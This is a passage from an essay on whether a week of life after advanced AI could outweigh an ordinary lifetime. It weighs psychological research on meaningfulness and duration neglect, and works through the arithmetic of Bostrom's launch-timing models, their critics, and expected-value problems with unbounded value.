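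The results vary with the sample. *Naturalistic psilocybin use is associated with persisting improvements in mental health* surveyed people who took psilocybin outside a laboratory, and 29.9% placed the experience in their top ten two to four weeks later. The figure was 76% in *Persisting Reductions in Cannabis, Opioid, and Stimulant Misuse After Naturalistic Psychedelic Use*, an online survey about psychedelics and drug misuse. Expectations may also have an effect. *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects* describes an earlier psilocybin study by Griffiths and colleagues, whose 30 volunteers all took part in religious or spiritual activities. The researchers told them before the session that it could increase their awareness and insight.

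Even taken at face value, the highest figures only rank experiences. On the scale in *Meditating on psychedelics*, a study of the drugs DMT and harmine, 0 means no more meaningful than everyday experiences, 6 means among the five most meaningful of one's life, and 7 means the single most meaningful. An answer of 7 doesn't show how much more meaningful the experience was than the others. Being the best of the 4,174 weeks in an 80-year life doesn't make a week worth 4,174 average ones, just as the tallest of 4,174 adults is less than twice as tall as the average.

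Meaningful experiences are not always good either. A parent's death may be among the most meaningful events in a person's life. In the survey of people who took psilocybin outside a laboratory, 14.6% also placed the experience among the ten most psychologically challenging of their lives.

To get a ratio, researchers would have to ask how many ordinary weeks people would give up to have the experience again. In his remark about a month of ecstasy, Rachels predicts how experienced judges would answer such a question, but nobody has tested his prediction.

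These experiences can also change the values of the person judging them. *Navigating groundlessness* is based on interviews with 26 people who struggled with their beliefs after taking psychedelics. Eight had gone from a materialist, atheist worldview to a spiritual one, and one woman, formerly an atheist dominatrix, had taken vows as a Buddhist nun. If she now calls the experience the most important of her life, she is judging it partly by values it gave her. Anyone who praises a post-AI life after living it could likewise be judging it partly by values they gained from it.

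### Predicting how a new life would feel

People often misjudge how they would feel in new circumstances. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, writes that people commonly judge a lasting condition by how it would feel to enter it, ignoring that they would get used to it. They also exaggerate the importance of whatever has changed, which he calls a focusing illusion.

Both mistakes may help explain why healthy people tend to think an illness is worse than patients do. In 1982, the psychologist Roxane Silver found that people with spinal cord injuries reported strong negative emotions a week after their accident, but two months later happiness was their strongest emotion. Someone who imagines such an injury may think only of the first week. Relatives of the hospital patients over 80 may have made a similar mistake when they overestimated how much time the patients would give up for better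 health.

By Mill's rule, the patients should usually be the better judges, because most of them have been healthy too. But illness may have changed what they value, or what they mean when they call their health good. So even when many people have been both healthy and ill, we may not know whose rating to accept.

The disagreement is also small compared with the one about post-AI life. If healthy people scored a condition at 0.4 and patients scored it at 0.6, their estimates would differ by a factor of 1.5. We can't use such cases to check whether people could recognise a life thousands of times better than their own, because nobody in these cases has such a life.

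If people make the same mistakes about good changes, they will overrate a post-AI life. The first week might be astonishing, but the claim is about an average week, which would be more like the five-hundredth and might be merely pleasant. But research on adaptation studies unmodified human brains. If engineers could prevent a mind from getting used to pleasure, the five-hundredth week might be as good as the first. Forecasting errors are therefore a better reason to doubt a concrete utopia for people like us than one that redesigns the mind.

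### Forgetting how long a life is

Comparing a week with a lifetime requires people to take length into account, and they often don't. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed 32 people pleasant and unpleasant film clips of different lengths, and had another 96 rank the same clips by how much each added to overall pleasantness or unpleasantness. A clip's length had little effect on the evaluations.

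*When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which people read a series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly given every five minutes by someone going through an unpleasant experience, such as listening to loud drilling. The worst and last ratings together explained 94% of the variation in how bad people judged the whole episode to be. Adding its length explained only another 3%. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis, also found that peaks and endings matter more than duration.

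Diener, Wirtz and Oishi extended this to whole lives in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (2001). In three studies, people rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. Diener and his colleagues named this the James Dean effect, after the actor who died young. People also preferred a terrible life with some less terrible years at the end to the same life without them. Adding the milder years in the middle of a life had a weaker effect.

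LitCharts' guide to Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* describes one of the invented lives, that of a woman called Jen. She was extremely happy until she died instantly in a car crash, aged 30 or 60 depending on the version. Other readers were told that she had lived five more years, which were pleasant but less happy. According to Margin Notes' *Life as a Story*, a reader's notes on the same book, doubling her life from 30 to 60 years did not make it seem more desirable, and adding the five years made people think it contained less happiness in total.

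These answers make sense if people were judging the average year. Suppose a very happy year is worth 9 points and a slightly happy one 6.

| Jen's life | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 very happy years | 270 | 9.0 |
| 60 very happy years | 540 | 9.0 |
| 60 very happy years and 5 slightly happy ones | 570 | 8.8 |

People who judge lives by their average welfare would accept the week claim too easily. Suppose a post-AI week scores 10 for welfare and the weeks of an 80-year life average 7. The week has the higher average, but it contains only about 1/2,900 as much welfare as the whole life. Someone who finds the week claim obvious may only be noticing that the week would be better while it lasted. Judging by averages would also lead people to underrate a 1,400-year life of ordinary quality, because its average is the same as that of an ordinary 80-year life.

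Even the imaginary judge who lived 80 ordinary years and then a post-AI week might make this mistake. That week would be both the best and the last of her life, so she would favour it if she judged her life the way people judged Jen's.

Neglecting duration is a mistake only if length matters. It is hard to believe that Jen was better off dying in the crash than living five more pleasant years, though those who deny that value adds up could cite the James Dean effect as support. People do pay attention to length when a choice makes it explicit. In *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, Australian adults compared health states lasting different lengths of time. Some wanted more years to spend with their loved ones or in the hope of a medical breakthrough. Almost half gave answers suggesting they could tolerate a very poor state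 for a while but would prefer not to stay in it longer. The point at which extra time became unwelcome ranged from three months to two years.

People's ratings of their own lives may not reflect time well either. Henwood, Guerreiro and colleagues found in *The duration of daily activities* (2022) that people who spent longer in happier activities did not report being happier overall. Either the extra time added little happiness or the ratings did not capture it. Henwood and colleagues think the result casts doubt on current ways of measuring happiness. If such ratings don't reflect a few extra hours of a good activity, we can't rely on them to compare a week with 80 years.

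None of this research comes close to testing the week claim. Jen's longest life was just over twice as long as her shortest, while an ordinary life is 4,174 times as long as a week.

### Goods beyond words

We can't claim both that post-AI life is 5,000 times better than ordinary life and that it is so far beyond our concepts that evidence from ordinary life is irrelevant. Some people might make the second claim, and Bostrom's imaginary correspondent compares describing post-AI life to fighting a charging elephant with a pen. But a ratio measures two things in the same unit. The number 5,000 is only a figure of speech unless we have a unit that applies to both an ordinary week and a post-AI week, and if we have one, the value of the post-AI week is not entirely beyond our concepts.

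Someone might still be able to measure a good that they can't describe. You may be unable to describe the taste of Vegemite and still know how much you would pay for it. A person who had lived a post-AI week could say how many ordinary years they would exchange for another. They would base that number on their experience of both, but the rest of us would know only that they couldn't describe the week.

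People often say that mystical experiences are beyond words. *Chaplains in Psychedelic Assisted Therapy* lists this "ineffability" among their typical features, along with unity, sacredness and positive mood. The paper is right to list positive mood separately, because extreme pain and grief can also be beyond words. The fact that an experience can't be described doesn't show that it is good, or how good it is.

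People who can't describe an experience can still tell us that it was better than another. If everyone who had looked into the mystery box preferred it to anything else they had done that day, we could believe them without knowing what they saw. The claim that a post-AI week is better than a whole ordinary life also only ranks one above the other, so the same kind of testimony could establish it, if people who had lived both said they would choose the week. Until they do, the claim that post-AI weeks are beyond words gives us no more reason to think that one is better than a life than to think it is better than an afternoon.

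### Do we understand suffering better than joy?

We might instead underrate post-AI life because we can imagine extreme suffering more easily than extreme joy. Most people have felt enough pain to have some idea of why torture is terrible, but fewer have felt a joy so strong that they would give up years of their lives to have it again. In his letter, Bostrom suggests that our memories of both extremes soon fade, but pain may leave stronger reminders.

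We could try to correct for this by using pain as a yardstick. Suppose you would give up 365 ordinary days of your life to avoid one day of the worst torture. That day is then as bad as 365 ordinary days are good. If an equally strong joy is possible, a day of it is worth an ordinary year, and a week of it is worth seven. For the joyful week to be worth 80 years, you would have to be willing to give up about 11.4 years to avoid the day of torture. Some people probably would, so this is a more natural way than most to argue that a week could be worth an ordinary lifetime.

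But it depends on two doubtful steps. The first is treating the number of years you would give up to avoid a day of torture as a measure of how bad the day would feel. You might also be giving up those years to avoid injuries and nightmares that last for years. Kahneman adds that losses may outweigh gains more in our decisions than in our experience, so that number may exaggerate how bad the day would be.

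The second is to assume that joy can be as strong as the worst pain. If Shulman and Bostrom's evolutionary argument is right, engineers might be able to make this possible, even if human brains can't manage it now. But you would be valuing the joy based on its supposed symmetry with pain, without having felt anything like it. Someone who had felt both might say the joy was wonderful but still refuse a day of torture in exchange for a day of it.

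## How much does a decision depend on the answer?

Nobody can yet say how many times better a post-AI life would be, but some decisions may be the same whether the answer is ten or ten thousand. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lets us check this for the decision of whether and when to launch AI that far surpasses human intelligence. He counts only the interests of people alive now, which he calls a person-affecting perspective, and leaves possible future generations for later work. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will die within decades if nothing changes.

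### Now or never

In the simplest model, people must launch now or never. Without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average, and with it they have about 1,400. If x is the risk that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%

This threshold depends only on length of life. If a successful launch added just 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the threshold would be 33%.

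Bostrom then adds quality. If a year of the longer life is worth R times an ordinary year, the threshold becomes 1 − 40 ÷ (1,400 × R), which is 98.6% if R is 2 and 99.7% if R is 10. Quality makes little difference here because length alone already justifies a very high risk.

It makes more difference if people discount the future. At 3% a year, as we saw, the two life expectancies are worth 18.2 and 32.6 years now. The threshold is then:

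x < 1 − 18.2 ÷ (32.6 × R), or roughly 1 − 0.56 ÷ R

Bostrom does not discount in his now-or-never model, so these thresholds are calculated from his assumptions rather than taken from his results. The threshold is 44% if post-AI years are as good as ordinary ones, 72% if they are twice as good and 94% if they are ten times as good. If they are 4,174 times as good, the ratio in the week claim, the threshold is 99.987%, so a 1 in 7,500 chance of surviving would be enough.

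When R grows tenfold, the chance of success that people need falls to a tenth. A huge R can therefore justify a now-or-never gamble that would otherwise be absurd, but it is needed only when the risk is extreme. At a 10% risk, launching is the better choice even if post-AI years are only 62% as good as ordinary ones. At a 90% risk, R has to be at least 5.6. Only someone who puts the risk above 99.4% needs an R of more than 100.

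### Now or later

In practice, people could launch advanced AI later. In Bostrom's next models, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year as researchers make AI safer, while people keep dying at the ordinary rate. For example, the risk might fall by 10% a year while people discount the future at 3%.

Suppose also that post-AI life is so good that an ordinary year spent waiting for it counts for almost nothing. If the risk is 50%, launching now gives a 50% chance of reaching that life. Waiting a year raises the chance to 55%, but deaths and discounting reduce its value by about 5%, making it worth about 52%, so waiting is better. If the risk is 20%, launching now gives an 80% chance. Waiting a year raises it to 82%, which is worth about 78% after the same deduction, so launching now is better.

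Neither calculation used the value of post-AI life. If that life were a hundred times better, the losses from a failed launch and from a year's delay would both be a hundred times larger, so the two effects would cancel out.

Bostrom's formula for the highest risk at which an immediate launch is best is:

p* = B × (C − A) ÷ (C × (B + r))

A is the discounted value of people's remaining ordinary life, and C is the discounted value of a post-AI life. B is the combined yearly rate of death and discounting, here 0.025 + 0.03 = 0.055. The risk falls at rate r, which is about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year. As C grows, (C − A) ÷ C approaches 1, so p* approaches B ÷ (B + r), or about 34%. If the current risk p is above p*, the best wait is ln(p ÷ p*) ÷ r years.

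The table compares the two kinds of decision. The figures are again arithmetic from Bostrom's formulas.

| Quality of a post-AI year, relative to an ordinary year | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Highest risk for launching now, if people can wait | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 15% | 11.3 years |
| 2 | 72% | 25% | 6.7 years |
| 10 | 94% | 32% | 4.1 years |
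| 1,000 | 99.94% | 34% | 3.6 years |
| 4,174 | 99.987% | 34% | 3.6 years |

If post-AI years are twice as good as ordinary ones rather than equally good, the best wait is more than four years shorter. If they are 4,174 times as good rather than 1,000 times, the best wait is about a day and a half shorter. So the best date depends on whether post-AI life would be somewhat better than ordinary life, but hardly at all on whether the week claim is true.

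Several other unknowns matter more, including how fast the risk falls. Suppose post-AI life is twice as good as ordinary life and the risk starts at 50%. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, people should launch at once, because waiting gains them little. If it falls by 10% a year, they should wait 6.7 years. If it falls by 50% a year, they should wait 3.2 years, because most of the danger is soon gone.

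Life expectancy matters too. If the risk falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live another 60 years should favour an immediate launch only if the risk is below 21%. For someone who expects to live another ten years, the threshold is 49%. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor generally have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable.

The effect of discounting depends on the ratio of the value of a post-AI year to that of an ordinary year, but only when that ratio is low. If post-AI years are no better than ordinary ones, discounting at 3% lowers the threshold for an immediate launch from 19% to 15%, because the extra centuries count for less. If they are twice as good, discounting raises the threshold from 19% to 25%, because impatient people lose more by waiting for a better life.

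In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers can study a system that is ready to launch. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for a few months or years before launching. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If an effective treatment for ageing arrived first, fewer people would die during the wait, and a longer pause could be best. He also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good, for example by pushing development into secret military programmes.

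The value of post-AI life cancels out only because it is the same for every launch date. Suppose a hasty launch would lead to lives ten times as good as ours, while waiting ten years would lead to lives a thousand times as good. Deaths and discounting over those ten years would reduce the value of the later launch by about 42%, but the lives it led to would be a hundred times better. The decision would then depend on the ratio between the values of two kinds of post-AI life, and we know even less about that than about the ratio between post-AI life and our own.

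### What the models leave out

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A reader of the paper used this to construct a second deal. In the first deal, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for another 1,400 years. In the second, 97% of people certainly die so that the other 3% can live that long. Either way, a person gets an average of 42 more years, slightly more than the 40 they have now, so both deals are worth taking under the simple model.

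The reader thinks almost everyone would find the second deal horrible. But to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the first is worse, because the survivors of the second could have descendants.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, not that a risk that high is acceptable. His later models include some of the considerations it ignores. He also said that killing people at random may be different from allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes are equally good by some measure. And the second deal would leave people with very unequal lives, even if everyone started with the same chance of surviving.

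These replies give reasons to think the second deal is worse than the first, but they don't answer the point about descendants, because Bostrom gives descendants no value in any of his models. The reader added that launching at a high risk can also be the best choice in the later models. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, and people do not discount the future, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%.

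The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, also objects to leaving out future generations. He thinks Bostrom's analysis seems to support reckless policies, which Bostrom can disown by calling it only one perspective among several. Häggström holds him responsible for publishing this perspective first and leaving the others for a future that may never come.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom mostly counts people's well-being rather than their preferences. If we asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, Häggström expects that they would not say 95%, or even 1%, but would think we were crazy. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

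Bostrom has replied to similar criticisms from readers that the person-affecting stance is worth exploring because it might be part of a more plausible view. He said he would not argue that the stance is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might exist in the distant future. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy to the end.

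People also care about their families. In the paper, Bostrom argues that this makes little difference overall, because concern for children and grandchildren is a reason to wait, while concern for parents and grandparents is a reason to hurry. That may be right, but no similar concern offsets concern for humanity's survival. As Bostrom notes, he showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best from an impersonal perspective if they make extinction less likely.

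We can add this concern to the now-or-never choice. Suppose a person values humanity's survival, apart from their own, at K times the rest of their ordinary life, and expects humanity to survive if nobody launches. If V is the value of their post-AI life in the same unit, the highest risk they should accept is:

(V − 1) ÷ (V + K)

If post-AI years are ten times as good as ordinary ones, V is about 18 after discounting, and setting K to 100 lowers the threshold from 94% to 14%. At the ratio in the week claim, V is about 7,500, and the threshold is still 98.7% when K is 100. So the week claim can matter a great deal to someone who cares about more than their own life, because it affects whether their own gain could outweigh everything else they care about.

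The models also give a failed launch a value of zero, as if everyone would die painlessly. Some readers objected that failure could be worse than that, for example if a few powerful people dominated everyone else forever. If advanced technology could make lives thousands of times better than ours, it could presumably also make them terrible on a similar scale. If every failure were as bad as success is good, no value ratio could justify a risk of failure above 50%.

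### What economic growth would be worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) reaches much more cautious results by asking how much people would gain from being richer. In his simple model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a 1% chance of human extinction. All the growth and risk occur at once, and if humanity survives, people keep the higher consumption forever.

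The best time to stop depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI, which adds 10% to consumption and puts 1% of the value of life at risk, is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

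How soon this happens depends on γ, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Rise in consumption | Years of using AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2%, people should stop using the AI once a year of life was worth five times a year's consumption. It is already worth six times, so they should not use the AI at all, even if γ is 1. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

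When γ is 2 or 3, well-being has a ceiling, however much consumption rises. If γ is 2, a year at the average American level of consumption scores 6 in Jones's model, and a year of infinite consumption scores 7. By that measure, infinite wealth would make life only 1.17 times as good, and in a now-or-never choice it would justify a risk of at most 14%. If γ is 1, there is no ceiling, but well-being still rises very slowly. Multiplying consumption by 55 makes a year about 1.67 times as good, and making a year 4,174 times as good would take about 10<sup>10,874</sup> times today's consumption.

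If γ is 1, however, infinite consumption would mean infinite well-being. Houlden (2024), in a summary for non-economists, explains that this could justify any risk short of certain extinction.

Jones finds that people should accept a much larger risk of extinction if AI also helps them live longer. Additional wealth adds less and less to well-being, but a lower death rate adds years of life, which can directly offset the years people risk losing to extinction. According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he found that halving the death rate would raise the acceptable risk from about 4% to 25% or more.

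This explains much of the difference between Jones and Bostrom. Putting Jones's ceiling of 1.17 into the discounted now-or-never formula gives a threshold of 52%, compared with 44% if quality does not improve. Extra years account for nearly all of the acceptable risk, and infinite wealth adds only eight percentage points.

But Jones's ceiling applies only to what consumption can do for people like us. A new kind of pleasure or a redesigned mind might make a week much better in ways that no one can buy today. We can learn little about the value of such changes from how quickly people lose interest in extra money.

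### Tiny chances of enormous value

If there is no limit to how good a life could be, very unlikely outcomes can decide what we should do. Suppose one plan gives you a 99% chance of a life worth 20 ordinary lives, and another gives you a one-in-a-billion chance of a life worth a trillion ordinary lives. If the plan you choose fails, you die. The first plan has an expected value of 19.8 ordinary lives and the second an expected value of 1,000, so if you maximise expected value, you have to choose the second. If its chance of success fell to one in a trillion, a large enough increase in the value of the life it offers would put it ahead again.

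This is the reckless side of the dilemma that Beckstead and Thomas describe. As with Anna's 1% and Ben's 0.1%, the numbers we know least about have the largest effect on the result.

Expected value can also be infinite even if every possible life is finite. Bostrom gets a life expectancy of 1,400 years by assuming a yearly death risk of about 0.07%. Suppose we instead think every rate between 0 and 0.07% is equally likely. The upper half of that range contributes about 990 years to expected lifespan. The next quarter is half as likely, but lives there are twice as long on average, so it contributes another 990 years. So does the next eighth, and so on without end. If the years are good, their value adds up, and we don't discount the future, the expected value of such a life is infinite.

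If some of these very long lives could be as bad as others are good, the expected good and the expected bad are both infinite, so the overall expected value is undefined. Hayden Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), argues that the expected value of humanity's whole future may be undefined in the same way. He considers views on which everyone's life counts equally, the total value is the sum of the value in each life, and the best option is the one with the highest expected value.

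He illustrates the problem with the Pasadena game. You toss a coin until it first lands heads. The prize is 2 if that happens on the first toss, −2 on the second and 8/3 on the third, and later prizes and losses keep growing. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives:

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

If we add the terms in this order, the total approaches about 0.69. But we can reach any total by adding the same terms in a different order, and nothing about the game makes one order the right one. So the game has no expected value, and we can't use expected value to compare it with anything, even with itself.

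Wilkinson thinks the distant future could resemble this game. In his model, life spreads through space in clusters, which the expansion of the universe eventually cuts off from one another. Each cluster may die out or start new ones. If clusters are at least as likely to start new ones as to die out, huge futures are probable enough to make the expected number of years of civilisation infinite. Those years might be good or bad on average, so the good possibilities contribute infinite expected value and the bad ones contribute infinite expected disvalue.

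If the model has any chance of being right, however small, the expected value of the whole future is undefined, and so is the expected value of everything we could do. We then couldn't say that saving a child's life is better than doing nothing, or even that two breakfast cereals with exactly the same effects on the future are equally good choices.

Wilkinson shows that we can repair expected value theory. We line up the possible outcomes from worst to best, ignore an equally probable slice at each end, and calculate the expected value of what remains. Then we keep shrinking the slices and see what number the result approaches. If good and bad futures mirror each other exactly, that number is zero. To compare two options, we apply the same method to the differences between them. This correctly ranks saving the child above doing nothing.

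The repair has two drawbacks. First, it violates independence, von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition that mixing each of two options with the same third option must not change which is better.

The second matters more here. If the future is more likely to be good than bad, making a good future even slightly more probable is better than any finite benefit to people alive now. Wilkinson expects any faithful extension of expected value theory to imply this. His argument is about the value of all lives together, but a person who reasoned the same way about their own future would have to give up any finite benefit for a tiny increase in the chance of an immensely long and good life.

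### Putting a ceiling on value

A limit on how good or bad an outcome can be would solve both problems. Expected value would always be defined. And if no life could be worth more than 1,000 ordinary ones, no one should give up an ordinary life for a chance of less than one in 1,000 at a better one. The exponential function that Bostrom uses to check his results has a limit of about 250 discounted years. With that limit, no post-AI life could justify a now-or-never risk above 93% for someone whose remaining life is worth 18.2 discounted years.

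The drawback is that gains near the ceiling add almost no value. On the same function, a life worth 1,000 discounted years before the function is applied already has 98% of the maximum value. A person with that life ahead of them should refuse to take a 2% risk of death to gain an endless life, however blissful. If a similar limit applies to suffering, a trillion years of torture could be only slightly worse than a billion.

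The ceiling is also hard to place. A ceiling of 250 years rules out giving up an ordinary life for a one in 7,500 chance of a post-AI life, but a ceiling of 250 million years would allow a gamble with far worse odds. If we set the ceiling by judging which gambles seem too reckless, we can't then use it to justify that judgment.

Wilkinson raises related worries about escaping his problem by giving less weight to extreme outcomes. We would have to impose this attitude to risk on everyone, including people who don't share it. He suggests deciding how to treat risk by considering simple cases, where our judgements are clearest, rather than by choosing whatever makes the hard cases manageable. Harsanyi and others have also given strong arguments for being neutral about risk in moral decisions. If these arguments are right, anyone who adds up welfare across people but is not neutral about risk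 has to reject some very plausible principle.

A ceiling could apply to how much an outcome counts in a decision without applying to welfare itself. Someone who accepted such a ceiling could believe that one week of post-AI life is worth more than their whole ordinary life, and still refuse to give up their ordinary life for a 1-in-7,500 chance of centuries of such weeks.
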